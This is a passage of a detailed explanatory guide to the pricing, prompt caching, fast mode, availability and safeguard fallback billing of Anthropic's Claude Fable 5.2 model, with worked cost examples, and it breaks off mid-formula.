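# Claude Fable 5.2: price, fast mode and where it is available

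## What Claude Fable 5.2 is and how access to it is sold

Claude Fable 5.2 is a large language model, a system that reads and writes text, from the AI company Anthropic. It is the most capable model Anthropic offers to the general public, and the company recommends it for long, difficult technical work such as software engineering, scientific research and quantitative finance. Anthropic released it on November 9, 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of the same model for organizations Anthropic has verified.

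Developers pay for the model by the token, a unit of text that averages about four characters of English. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens sent to the model and $40 per million tokens it generates. Both rates are 20% lower than those of the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cost $10 and $50 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Fable 5.2 also generates text up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). An optional fast mode generates tokens up to 2.5 times faster at double the price.

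Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on September 1. Fable 5.1 kept the same basic rates but cut the price of rereading text the model had already processed by 75%, which Axios expected to make long-running agents cheaper (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Fable 5.1 is still on sale at its old price, so customers whose software requests it keep paying $10 and $50. Anthropic will not retire it before September 1, 2027.

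### Fable's place in Anthropic's range

Fable stands at the top of four current models that anyone can buy. The prices below, from Anthropic's *Models overview*, are per million tokens.

| Model | Sent to the model | Generated by it | Work Anthropic suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | Demanding reasoning, long projects by agents |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | Coding by agents, knowledge work |
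| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | General use where speed also matters |
| Haiku 5.5 | from $0.10 | from $0.50 | High-volume jobs such as sorting and extraction |

From Sonnet upward, each step doubles the price. Anthropic advises most customers to start with Opus 5.5 and to move to Fable only for especially hard or long work, or when their own tests show that Opus still falls short at higher settings. A week after the release, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz came to much the same view in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), finding Fable not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes and keeping it for difficult, complex or long tasks.

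The test scores on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, fit that advice fairly well. On FrontierCode 2.0, which checks whether code is good enough to merge into a real open-source project, Fable scored 49.1% and Opus 45.5%. The gap was smaller on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer (89.3% against 87.2%), and Opus was rated slightly higher in head-to-head comparisons on AA-Briefcase, a test of office-style knowledge work. Fable led by much more on the Remote Labor Index, another knowledge-work test (41.3% against 21.3%), and on a robotics simulation (64.9% against 39.4%). Anthropic chose these tests and reported the scores itself, but it had no obvious motive to understate its more expensive model's lead over one at half the price, so the narrow gaps are probably more trustworthy than the wide ones.

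A higher price per token doesn't always mean a higher price per task. *Claude models explained*, Anthropic's guide to choosing among its models, argues that a more capable model can end up cheaper because it often needs fewer turns and less thinking to get a job right. Whether that holds for Fable depends heavily on the job.

Mythos 5.2 costs the same as Fable 5.2 and runs on the same underlying model, but the two have different safeguards. Fable's safeguards flag many queries about cybersecurity and biology. In most Claude applications, Opus 4.8 then answers the flagged cybersecurity queries and Opus 5 answers the biology ones. Both are less capable than Fable. Developers who build their own software have to set up this fallback themselves.

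Mythos has looser safeguards in these areas, but paying more is not enough to get access. Security teams apply through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and biomedical researchers through its Life Sciences Verification Program. Franzen and an older Anthropic guide both described Mythos as reserved for members of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic program for vetted users, but the November announcement names the two verification programs and is the source to rely on for version 5.2.

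### Tokens, thinking and effort

Programs send requests to the model and receive replies through an API (application programming interface). Anthropic charges for each request by the number of input and output tokens. Input tokens cover everything the program sends, including instructions, documents, and the earlier turns of the conversation. Output tokens cover everything the model generates. Images count as input and cost the same per token as text.

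Take a short request with 2,000 input tokens, perhaps a three-page document with a question about it, and a reply of 600 output tokens:

- Input: 2,000 × $8 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.016
- Output: 600 × $40 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.024
- Total: $0.04

The same request would have cost $0.05 on Fable 5.1, and it costs $0.02 on Opus 5.5. Because an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the short reply costs more than the document.

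The four-character rule is only good for rough estimates. Anthropic changed how it splits text into tokens with Opus 4.7, an earlier model, and eesel AI's *Claude Fable 5.1 pricing* reports that Fable 5.1 uses roughly 30% more tokens for the same text than models before Opus 4.7. If Fable 5.2 splits text the same way, using a token count from one of those older models will underestimate the bill by about a quarter.

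Much of the output may be thinking tokens, which the model usually writes to work through the problem before it answers. Anthropic bills them at the output rate. If the model in the example used another 2,000 tokens for thinking, the output would rise to 2,600 tokens and the cost of the request would triple to $0.12, for an answer of the same length.

Customers cannot turn off thinking in Fable 5.2, but they can adjust it with a setting called effort, which has five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. ngrok's *Claude Fable 5.2 is in AI Gateway* (2026) describes effort as a cost dial and warns that, in Anthropic's tests, a written instruction to answer without deliberating did not stop the thinking at medium effort or above. Fable defaults to high effort, at which it thinks before almost every reply, while Opus 5.5 defaults to medium. A developer who changes only the model's name from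 Opus to Fable will therefore probably use more tokens and pay more for each one.

Fable can take into account up to 1 million tokens of text at once (its context window), and a single reply can run to 128,000 tokens. At the standard rates, a prompt that nearly filled the window would cost close to $8, and a reply of the maximum length would cost $5.12. The other three current models have the same limits, so the length of a document is not in itself a reason to choose Fable.

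### Why agents depend on caching

An agent is a model that works in a loop. It reads the task, takes an action such as searching files or running a program, receives the result, and decides what to do next. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the software around it has to resend the whole conversation at every step. In a ten-step task, the model processes its opening instructions ten times. Oz's *How to Cut Claude Token Costs*, a guide from the software company Upstash, points out that the bill grows with the square of the session's length.

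Prompt caching lowers the cost of sending the same text repeatedly. Anthropic stores the processed form of a prompt, and the model reuses it when the next request begins with the same text. Storing text (a cache write) costs slightly more than ordinary input, at $10 per million tokens for a cache that lasts five minutes. Reusing it (a cache read) costs $0.20 per million tokens, one fortieth of the ordinary input price. A single reuse saves more than the extra cost of the write.

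Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and files, and every step adds 5,000 tokens of results and replies to the conversation. Over *n* steps it sends

20,000 × *n* + 5,000 × *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

input tokens in total. With caching, it pays the write price once for each new piece of text and the read price every time it sends that text again. The table assumes that each step follows within five minutes of the last, so that the cache never expires.

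| Steps | Input tokens sent | Input cost without caching | Input cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 425,000 | $3.40 | $0.72 |
| 100 | 26,750,000 | $214.00 | $10.40 |

Output is billed in addition to input, and caching doesn't reduce its cost. But if the model generated 1,000 tokens per step, the output for all 100 steps would cost only $4. Without caching, nearly the whole bill for a long session would be for processing the same text repeatedly. In this example, caching removes about 95% of the input cost, close to the maximum saving of roughly 97% that Anthropic's *Claude Platform* gives for long prompts.

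At Fable 5's rates, when a cache read cost $1 per million tokens, the input for the 100-step session would have cost about $32.70. Fable 5.1 reduced that to $13.00, and Fable 5.2 to $10.40. For this kind of work, the September change, which left the headline rates unchanged, saved far more than the 20% cut in November.

Caching also narrows the price gap between Fable and Opus. The discount on cache reads is 97.5% for Fable and 95% for Opus, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, so cached tokens cost $0.20 per million on either model. If Opus 5.5 went through the same 100 steps with the same number of tokens, its input would cost about $7.80. Fable's input would cost a third more, although its list price is double.

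These savings depend on the start of the prompt staying the same between requests. Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* therefore recommends putting fixed material, such as instructions and tool descriptions, first and letting the conversation grow after it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, manages its cache automatically, but Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* warns that switching models mid-session forces it to process the whole history again at full price.

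### Four ways to buy access

Developers can buy access directly from Anthropic through the Claude Platform, which includes the API. They pay per token at the rates above and request the model as `claude-fable-5-2`. By default, using Fable requires 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring, but eligible customers can, for now, arrange for no data to be retained.

Companies that already rent computing from Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud or Microsoft can buy Fable there, also by the token. The same cloud may offer two versions, one that Anthropic operates and one that the cloud company operates. Which version a customer uses affects, among other things, where cached prompts are stored. According to Anthropic's *prompt caching* guide for Claude Code, Claude Platform on AWS stores them on Anthropic's servers, while Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's own service for AI models, stores them on Amazon's.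 On Microsoft Foundry, the location depends on which hosting option the customer picks.

People who want to use Fable without writing software will usually take a subscription. Anthropic includes the model in its Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) described it as available to all eligible users, which in practice means users on a paid plan. Subscribers have usage limits, and long conversations reach them faster because they use more tokens, just as they raise an API bill. Anthropic gave subscribers extra Fable usage in the week of the release.

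Customers can also get access through other companies. Some build Claude into their own products, and a customer with a spending commitment to Anthropic can put it toward some of these products through the Claude Marketplace. Others run gateways, services that pass requests from one interface to models from several companies. ngrok added Fable 5.2 to its gateway on November 10 at Anthropic's prices, and customers can either pay with ngrok credits or connect an Anthropic account and have Anthropic bill them. The service may differ from Anthropic's even when the price per token is the same. ngrok's gateway, for example, has no fast mode for Fable 5.2 and runs fast-mode requests at standard speed and price. Whether caching works also depends on the gateway, and for an agent this could easily matter more than any difference in the listed price.

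## The standard rates and how a bill is computed

Anthropic prices Fable 5.2 per million tokens, with one rate for ordinary input, one for output and three for using the prompt cache. Franzen listed these rates beside those for Fable 5.1 on the day of the release.

| Token type | Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.1 | Multiple of the input price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $8.00 | $10.00 | 1 |
| Output | $40.00 | $50.00 | 5 |
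| Cache read | $0.20 | $0.25 | 0.025 |
| Cache write, five minutes | $10.00 | $12.50 | 1.25 |
| Cache write, one hour | $16.00 | $20.00 | 2 |

Every rate fell by exactly 20%. Anthropic defines its cache prices as multiples of the input price and kept those multiples the same, so when the input price fell from $10 to $8, the cache prices fell in proportion. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, compared the announcement with Anthropic's pricing page that evening and found the same 0.025 multiplier for cache reads as before.

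A job that uses the same tokens therefore costs 20% less on Fable 5.2 than on Fable 5.1, whatever its mix of input, output and caching. But a job may use more or fewer tokens on Fable 5.2, because the amount of thinking varies with the version and the effort setting.

### The bill as a formula

The cost of a request in dollars is

(8 × *I* + 10 × *W*₅ + 16 × *W*₆₀ + 0.20 × *R* + 40 × *O*) × *M* ÷ 1,000,000 + *T*

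where

- *I* is the number of input tokens that don't involve the cache
- *W*₅ and *W*₆₀ are the tokens written to the five-minute and one-hour caches
- *R* is the tokens read from the cache
- *O* is the output tokens, including thinking
- *M* is the product of any modifiers, such as the batch discount, and equals 1 for an ordinary request
- *T* is any separate charge for tools.

Each input token belongs to only one category, so a token written to the five-minute cache is billed at the $10 rate instead of the $8 rate.

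The API returns these counts with every reply, so customers can work out the cost themselves. Anthropic's *Pricing* includes a sample record for a request with one web search. At Fable 5.2's rates, and assuming a five-minute cache, it would cost about 33 cents:

| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | 105 tokens | $0.0008 |
| Cache write | 7,345 tokens | $0.0735 |
| Cache read | 7,123 tokens | $0.0014 |
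| Output | 6,039 tokens | $0.2416 |
| Web search | 1 search | $0.0100 |
| **Total** | | **$0.3273** |

Output makes up almost three-quarters of this bill. The cache write and the cache read involve about the same number of tokens, but the write costs fifty times as much. The record's `input_tokens` field counts only the 105 uncached tokens, out of more than 14,000 input tokens in total, so a cost tracker that treats this field as the total will undercount the input.

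Writing to the one-hour cache costs 60% more than writing to the five-minute cache. Compared with sending the text as ordinary input, a one-hour write costs an extra $8 per million tokens, and each later read saves $7.80. It therefore takes two reads to recover the extra cost of a one-hour write, while one is enough for the five-minute cache.

The one-hour cache is worth having when an agent has to wait, for example for a person to approve a step or for a slow test to finish. Writing 200,000 tokens to the cache costs $2.00 for five minutes or $3.20 for an hour. If the agent waits for ten minutes, the five-minute cache expires and writing the same text again costs another $2.00, so one such pause makes the one-hour cache cheaper.

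### Modifiers and how they stack

Some conditions multiply all the token charges in a request. The October 2026 edition of Anthropic's pricing documentation contains the full rules, but it predates Fable 5.2, so the last column gives the basis for applying each rule to the new version.

| Condition | Multiplier | Input and output on Fable 5.2 | Basis for Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-only processing | 1.1 | $8.80 and $44 | Anthropic confirms it by name |
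| Fast mode | 2 | $16 and $80 | Anthropic confirms it by name |
| Long prompt | 1 | $8 and $40 | General rule for Claude 4.6 and later models |
| Batch job | 0.5 | $4 and $20 | October rule for every model then listed |

**US-only processing** is for customers who need the model to run in the United States. Anthropic's product page for Fable 5.2 lists the 1.1 multiplier for input and output tokens, and the October documentation lists it for cache writes and reads as well. By default, Anthropic may process a request anywhere in its global network, at the standard price.

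**Long prompts** carry no surcharge. Anthropic charges the same rate per token for a request of 900,000 tokens ($7.20 before any output) as for one of 9,000 (about 7 cents). *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), from the price tracker ModelIndex.ai, also lists a single pair of standard rates for the full window of 1 million tokens.

**Batch jobs** are for work that can wait. The customer submits many requests together, Anthropic processes them asynchronously, and both input and output cost half the standard price. In October this discount covered every Claude model in the price table, including Fable 5.1 at $5 for input and $25 for output. It probably applies to Fable 5.2 too, but the current price is worth checking before budgeting a large batch. If it does, a batch job on Fable 5.2 costs the same per token as ordinary requests to Opus 5.5. Customers can't combine batch processing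 with fast mode.

Modifiers stack by multiplication. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a list of prices effective August 31, shows this clearly for Fable 5.1. A cache read in a US-only batch job cost $0.1375 per million tokens, which is the input price multiplied by all three factors:

$10 × 0.025 × 0.5 × 1.1 = $0.1375

The same calculation for Fable 5.2, starting from $8, gives $0.11. ModelIndex.ai provides some direct evidence that stacking still works this way. It lists cache reads in fast mode at $0.40, exactly double the standard rate.

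These are all list prices. Anthropic negotiates volume discounts with large customers case by case, so some companies will pay less than the formula gives.

### Charges for tools

Agents often use tools, such as a search engine or a program that controls a web browser. Most of the cost of using them is ordinary token cost, because tool descriptions and results count as input. Anthropic charges separately for a few tools that it runs itself. The rates below come from the October documentation. Most are per use or per hour and don't depend on the model, so the new version probably hasn't changed them.

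Web search costs $10 per 1,000 searches, or one cent each, regardless of how many results come back. Anthropic doesn't charge for failed searches. On Fable 5.2, 1,250 input tokens also cost one cent, so the text a search adds to the conversation can easily cost more than the search itself.

Fetching a web page has no fee beyond the tokens. Anthropic estimates about 2,500 tokens for an average page, 25,000 for a large documentation page and 125,000 for a research paper PDF. At $8 per million tokens, reading each once would cost 2 cents, 20 cents and $1.00 respectively. Developers can cap the number of tokens a fetch adds.

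Running code in Anthropic's environment is free when the request also includes the current web search or web fetch tool. Otherwise each organization gets 1,550 free hours a month and then pays 5 cents an hour per container, with a minimum of five minutes.

Tools that operate a computer or browser add a lot of input to a request. Anthropic puts their built-in instructions at about 4,500 tokens for computer use and 6,600 for browser use. On Fable 5.2, these instructions would cost roughly 4 to 5 cents per uncached request, and about a tenth of a cent when they come from the cache. Screenshots also count as input.

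Customers can also have Anthropic host the whole agent through Claude Managed Agents. This adds 8 cents for each hour the agent runs, measured to the millisecond and excluding time it spends waiting for a person. The batch discount doesn't apply to these sessions.

### The price since Mythos Preview

Fable's price history begins with Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic offered only to vetted partners. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, it priced both at $10 for input and $50 for output, which it described as less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview must therefore have cost more than $20 for input and $100 for output.

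| Version | Release | Input | Output | Cache read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Before June 2026 | Over $20 | Over $100 | |
| Fable 5 | June 9 | $10 | $50 | $1.00 |
| Fable 5.1 | September 1 | $10 | $50 | $0.25 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 9 | $8 | $40 | $0.20 |

The September cut lowered only the cache-read multiplier, from 0.1 to 0.025. Like the November cut, it applied only to the new version. Anthropic's August price list still has cache reads at $1.00 for Fable 5, compared with $0.25 for Fable 5.1.

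Anthropic estimated that Fable 5.1 would cost about 25% less than Fable 5 for typical workloads and up to 45% less for heavily agentic ones, Free Press Journal reported. The newspaper presented the cut as a response to customer complaints about cost.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have given a reason for the November cut. Its product page lists the new prices next to the old ones without explanation, and neither Franzen nor Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, quotes one from the company. Forlini cites competition with OpenAI, slower revenue growth in the third quarter and Anthropic's coming stock market listing as context, but Anthropic has not confirmed that any of these led to the cut.

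### One session at three prices

The two cuts affect different parts of a bill. An agent session might, for example, write 200,000 tokens to the five-minute cache, read 3 million tokens from it over many steps, and generate 60,000 tokens of output.

| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache writes (200,000) | $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.00 |
| Cache reads (3,000,000) | $3.00 | $0.75 | $0.60 |
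| Output (60,000) | $3.00 | $3.00 | $2.40 |
| **Total** | **$8.50** | **$6.25** | **$5.00** |

The September cut saved $2.25, or 26%, all of it from cache reads. The November cut saved another $1.25, or 20%, spread across the whole bill. Together they reduced the session's cost by 41%.

The September cut lowered the price of cache reads by 75% and changed no other price, so a customer's percentage saving was 0.75 times the share of their bill that went on cache reads. Anthropic's estimate of a 25% saving implies that cache reads made up a third of the bill on Fable 5, and its estimate of 45% implies that they made up 60%.

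| Share of the Fable 5 bill spent on cache reads | Saving from the September cut | Saving from both cuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20% |
| One third | 25% | 40% |
| 60% | 45% | 56% |

Anthropic's estimates look reasonable for long-running agents. *Two Meters* (paddo, 2026) priced ten days of one developer's coding sessions at list rates and put cache reads at 67% over 8,002 turns on Fable 5. If that figure is a share of the cost, the September cut would have halved the bill, a slightly larger saving than Anthropic's upper estimate. But programs that send short, unrelated questions and never use the cache saved nothing in September. The November cut was their first price reduction since Fable 5 came out.

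The cuts also changed the makeup of the bill. In the example session, cache reads fell from 35% of the bill on Fable 5 to 12% on Fable 5.2. Output now accounts for 48% and cache writes for 40%. Making cache reads free would save only another 60 cents on this session. A customer who wants to reduce the bill further would do better to check how much the model generates and whether the software writes the same text to the cache more than once.

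The same formula gives the cost of the session under other settings. Without caching, the 3.2 million input tokens would cost $25.60 and the whole session $28.00. The session would cost $6.20 with the one-hour cache, or $5.50 with the five-minute cache and US-only processing.

### When safeguards pass a request to Opus

When Fable's safeguards block a request and an Opus model answers instead, users don't pay Fable rates for the answer, but Anthropic may charge for the blocked attempt on Fable. Some secondary sources leave out this possible charge. KNTS, for example, wrote in *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.1 with stronger coding and lower cache costs* that users don't pay Fable rates for requests that the fallback models handle.

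The charge for a blocked attempt on Fable 5.2 depends on when the block happens and what triggered it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* gives the rules, and its *Refusals and fallback*, written for developers, gives them in more detail.

If the block comes before Fable has generated any output, Anthropic charges for the input in three cases:

- biology
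- work on developing frontier language models
- attempts to make the model reveal its reasoning.

Anthropic charges for blocked requests in only those three cases, which don't include cybersecurity. It says it does so to disrupt coordinated attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it chose these cases because they had the lowest false-alarm rates as of September 2026. It may change the list.

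If the block comes after Fable has started to reply, Anthropic charges for the input and the output so far at Fable's rates, whatever the subject. It charges separately for the answer from Opus, at Opus rates. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the two models that take over from Fable, both cost $5 for input and $25 for output, slightly more than the newer Opus 5.5.

The table applies these rules to a request with 2,000 input tokens and 600 output tokens. It assumes that any block comes before the first word of output, that token counts are the same for both models, and that nothing comes from the cache.

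| Reason for the block | Charge for Fable | Model that answers | Charge for Opus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No block | $0.040 | Fable 5.2 | | $0.040 |
| Cybersecurity | $0 | Opus 4.8 | $0.025 | $0.025 |
| Biology | $0.016 | Opus 5 | $0.025 | $0.041 |
| Frontier model development | $0.016 | Opus 5 | $0.025 | $0.041 |
| Revealing reasoning | $0.016 | None | | $0.016 |

A biologist whose question triggers the safeguards thus pays slightly more for an answer from Opus than one from Fable would have cost. The amounts here are tiny but grow with the length of the input. Something the user didn't write can also trigger a block, because the safeguards check everything the model reads, including files and search results.

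In a long conversation, Opus also can't use the text cached for Fable after the switch. Writing a 100,000-token conversation to Opus 5's five-minute cache would normally cost about 63 cents. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a credit that avoids this charge. Anthropic bills the retry as though the conversation had been on Opus from the start, so the 100,000 tokens count as cache reads and cost 5 cents.

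Claude's own apps and Anthropic's ready-made fallback tools for the API apply the credit automatically. A program without fallback receives a refusal. Developers who write their own retry get the credit only if, within five minutes, they send back a code that comes with the refusal. Batch jobs don't qualify for the credit.

Opus can cost more than Fable even with the credit. Cache reads cost $0.50 per million tokens on Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and $0.20 on Fable 5.2. A turn with 200,000 tokens of cached conversation and a 2,000-token reply costs 15 cents on either Opus model and 12 cents on Fable.

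After a switch, Claude's apps stay on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes back. On the API, Anthropic's automatic fallback sends later requests in the same conversation straight to Opus for about an hour, so that the customer doesn't keep paying for attempts that Fable would probably refuse. Developers who track their spending need the `usage.iterations` field in each reply, which lists the attempts, because the main token counts cover only the model that gave the final answer and leave out any charge for the attempt on Fable.

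## Fast mode: what it speeds up and what it costs

Fast mode runs the same Fable 5.2 model but generates up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second, at double the standard price ($16 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens). Anthropic says quality and capabilities stay the same. Mythos 5.2 has the same option at the same price.

Fable 5.2 in fast mode costs a little over half of what Opus 4.6 did. When Anthropic launched fast mode on February 7, it charged six times the normal price for Opus 4.6, or $30 for input and $150 for output, not counting a short introductory discount, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026) in *Claude*. Anthropic was already describing the speed gain as 2.5 times. OpenAI sells a similar option, which it renamed from priority processing to Fast mode in July.

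### The 30% gain at standard speed

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 is up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1 even without fast mode, and customers pay nothing extra for this gain. If both this gain and the claimed fast mode speedup held in full, Fable 5.2 in fast mode would be 3.25 times as fast as Fable 5.1 at standard speed and cost 60% more per token.

Both figures are Anthropic's own, and both are maximums. Independent measurements of Fable 5.2 are hard to find. On November 10, the day after the release, *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* had no measured speed for either mode. For the previous version, *Claude Fable 5.1* by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, gives 62.2 output tokens per second. Adding the full 30% would put Fable 5.2 at about 81 tokens per second at standard speed and about 202 in fast mode. The calculations below use these two estimates.

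### Why a whole job gains less

Fast mode mainly increases output tokens per second rather than shortening the wait for the first token, according to Anthropic's *快速模式*, the Chinese edition of its fast mode guide. A customer who sends a very long document will still have to wait for the model to process it. Thinking tokens are output, so thinking should speed up, and the visible answer may start sooner even if the first token doesn't.

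Agents also spend time on things the model doesn't do, such as running tests, loading web pages and waiting for a person's approval. If the model spends a share *p* of the total time generating tokens, fast mode makes the whole job faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p* ÷ 2.5)

Programmers know this as Amdahl's law. The table applies it to a job that takes an hour at standard speed.

| Share of time spent generating | Time in fast mode | Overall speed-up |
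|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24 minutes | 2.50 times |
| 90% | 28 minutes | 2.17 times |
| 75% | 33 minutes | 1.82 times |
| 50% | 42 minutes | 1.43 times |
| 25% | 51 minutes | 1.18 times |

An agent that spends half its time running tools therefore finishes only 1.43 times sooner, but its token bill still doubles.

### What an hour saved costs

The $5.00 agent session from the previous section generated 60,000 output tokens, which takes about 12.4 minutes at 81 tokens per second. Fast mode would cut that to 4.9 minutes, a saving of 7.4 minutes, and raise the session's price to $10.00. Each hour saved therefore costs about $40 extra.

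This estimate assumes that fast mode runs at its full 2.5 times the standard speed, that the job uses the same number of tokens at either speed, and that the whole session runs in one mode. The estimate also depends on the standard speed. An hour saved would cost about $31 at the 62.2 tokens per second measured for Fable 5.1, and $50 at 100 tokens per second, because a faster standard mode leaves less time to save. If fast mode only doubled the speed, an hour saved would cost about $49 at a standard speed of 81 tokens per second.

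Time spent on tools reduces the percentage of time saved, but the session still finishes 7.4 minutes earlier and costs $5.00 more.

The mix of input and output matters far more. Fast mode doubles the price of both input and output tokens, but nearly all the time it saves comes from the output, so jobs with a lot of input and little output are a poor fit. The table compares several jobs, including the short request and the 100-step agent from earlier sections.

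| Job | Extra cost | Time saved | Cost per hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short question (2,000 tokens in, 600 out) | $0.04 | 4.5 seconds | $32 |
| The $5.00 agent session | $5.00 | 7.4 minutes | $40 |
| 100-step agent with caching | $14.40 | 12.4 minutes | $70 |
| Question about a long document (200,000 in, 1,000 out) | $1.64 | 7.4 seconds | $800 |
| 100-step agent without caching | $218.00 | 12.4 minutes | $1,060 |

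Under these assumptions, the lowest possible price is about $19 per hour saved, for a job that is all output. The last row is a good reason to get caching working before trying fast mode.

Forty dollars an hour is less than many companies pay for a programmer's time, so fast mode can pay for itself when someone is waiting for the result and can't do anything else. It is worth little for a job that runs overnight. Anthropic similarly recommends fast mode for live debugging, rapid code changes and tight deadlines, and standard speed for long autonomous tasks and automated pipelines.

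Lowering the effort setting also saves time, and it saves money too. If lower effort halved the output of the example session, the session would finish 6.2 minutes sooner and cost $1.20 less. The model may do worse work when it thinks less, a risk that fast mode avoids. Customers can combine the two on simple tasks.

Opus 5.5 in fast mode costs $8 for input and $40 for output, the same as Fable 5.2 at standard speed. Customers can therefore choose between Fable's greater capability and Opus's faster setting at the same list price, although cache reads cost twice as much on Opus in fast mode ($0.40 against $0.20).

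### How the price combines with other charges

The caching and US-only multipliers apply on top of the fast mode price. The resulting rates for Fable 5.2, per million tokens, are as follows.

| Token type | Standard | Fast | Fast, US-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $8.00 | $16.00 | $17.60 |
| Output | $40.00 | $80.00 | $88.00 |
| Cache read | $0.20 | $0.40 | $0.44 |
| Cache write, five minutes | $10.00 | $20.00 | $22.00 |
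| Cache write, one hour | $16.00 | $32.00 | $35.20 |

Long prompts carry no surcharge in fast mode either. Fast mode is unavailable for batch jobs and for Priority Tier, under which customers commit to capacity in advance. Anthropic now lists batch prices for Fable 5.2 by name, which confirms that the October discount carried over. A token therefore costs four times as much in fast mode as in a batch job.

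### Turning it on

Developers turn on fast mode in the API by adding `speed: "fast"` to a request. The `usage.speed` field in the reply confirms which mode the request used. It doesn't give tokens per second, so developers have to time the model to measure the speedup.

In Claude Code, users type `/fast` to turn fast mode on or off. Fable 5.2 requires version 2.1.321 or later. A user who turned on fast mode for Opus and then switches to Fable returns to standard speed until they run the command again. After that, fast mode stays on in later sessions by default, so a user could forget about it and keep paying $80 per million output tokens. Organizations can make every session start at standard speed instead.

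Fast mode is no longer a research preview for Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5, but it still is for Opus 5. Anthropic scheduled its removal from Opus 4.8 for November 30.

Fast mode has its own rate limits, which cap how many tokens a customer can use per minute. Customers on the API's Start, Build and Scale tiers get a default allowance for Fable 5.2, but those on the free Evaluation tier have to upgrade first.

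When a program exceeds the limit, the API returns an error that includes how long to wait. Anthropic's software libraries retry up to twice by default, but they don't switch to standard speed automatically. Developers who would rather get a slower answer than wait to retry need to code the switch themselves. Claude Code switches automatically and continues at standard speed and price until fast mode has capacity again.

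### The cost of switching in the middle

Fast mode and standard speed use separate caches, so when a user first turns on fast mode in an existing conversation, Anthropic charges the full uncached price of $16 per million tokens for everything in it so far. For a conversation of 200,000 tokens, that comes to $3.20, compared with 4 cents to read the same text from the standard cache.

If the user wants only one quick reply of 5,000 tokens at that point, fast mode would raise its cost from 24 cents to $3.60 and deliver it about 37 seconds sooner. The user would be paying more than $300 extra for each hour saved.

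Each later switch, in either direction, means paying the uncached price again for part or all of the conversation. Claude Code's automatic switches at the rate limit probably have the same effect, so a user who keeps hitting the limit could pay for the same text several times. Anthropic recommends turning fast mode on at the start of a session, when there is little or nothing to reprocess.

### How subscribers pay

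Subscribers to the Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans can turn on fast mode in Claude Code, but they pay for it with usage credits, which cover use beyond the plan's allowance. Fast mode uses these credits from the first token, even if the subscriber has ordinary usage left.

This makes fast mode a worse deal for many subscribers than for API customers. An API customer would pay $5.00 for the example session at standard speed, so fast mode adds $5.00. A subscriber with usage to spare could run the session at standard speed for no extra charge, but would pay the whole $10.00 in fast mode. Each hour saved costs that subscriber about $81, compared with about $40 for the API customer, though the subscriber keeps the plan usage for something else.

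If the credits run out during a session, Claude Code continues at standard speed. Subscribers on Pro, Max and Ultra can see their total credit spending for the month, but not how much of it went on fast mode. On Team and Enterprise plans, fast mode is off until an organization owner enables it.

### Where customers can get it

In October, Anthropic offered fast mode only on its own API and only for Opus models, as a research preview. Franzen found no fast rate for Fable 5.1 when comparing prices on the day of the release, so Fable 5.2 appears to be the first Fable model to have it. Anthropic has also extended fast mode to two of the three big clouds.

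| Service | Fast mode for Fable 5.2 | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Yes | $16 and $80 |
| Google Cloud, managed by Anthropic | Yes | $16 and $80 |
| Google Cloud, managed by Google | Yes | Set by Google |
| Microsoft Foundry, hosted by Anthropic | Yes | $16 and $80 |
| Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Azure | No, only Opus 5.5 | |
| Claude Platform on AWS | No | |
| Amazon Bedrock | No | |

On Microsoft Foundry, customers request fast mode by using a separate model name, `claude-fable-5-2-fast`, and leaving out the speed setting. Where Google manages the service, Google also sets the rate limits.

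Claude Code supports fast mode on fewer of these services. The `/fast` command works with Anthropic's API, subscriptions and Google Cloud's Agent Platform, where the region must be `global`, `us` or `eu`. It doesn't work with Microsoft Foundry, so a company that buys Fable there can use fast mode in its own software but not in Claude Code.

Even when a company routes Claude Code through a gateway, the program contacts Anthropic directly to check whether fast mode is available. If the company's network blocks that request, Claude Code may stay at standard speed even though the model works normally.

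Anthropic's hosted service, Claude Managed Agents, supports fast mode only for Opus models. Developers who want to use fast mode in an agent built on Fable have to run the agent themselves.

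## What a finished task costs

The 20% price cut makes a task 20% cheaper only if token use stays the same. Some tasks use so many more tokens on Fable 5.2 that they cost more than on Fable 5.1, and repeating a failed attempt adds to the cost.

### How many extra tokens cancel the cut

If a task uses a share *g* more tokens of every kind, its cost on Fable 5.2 is

0.8 × (1 + *g*)

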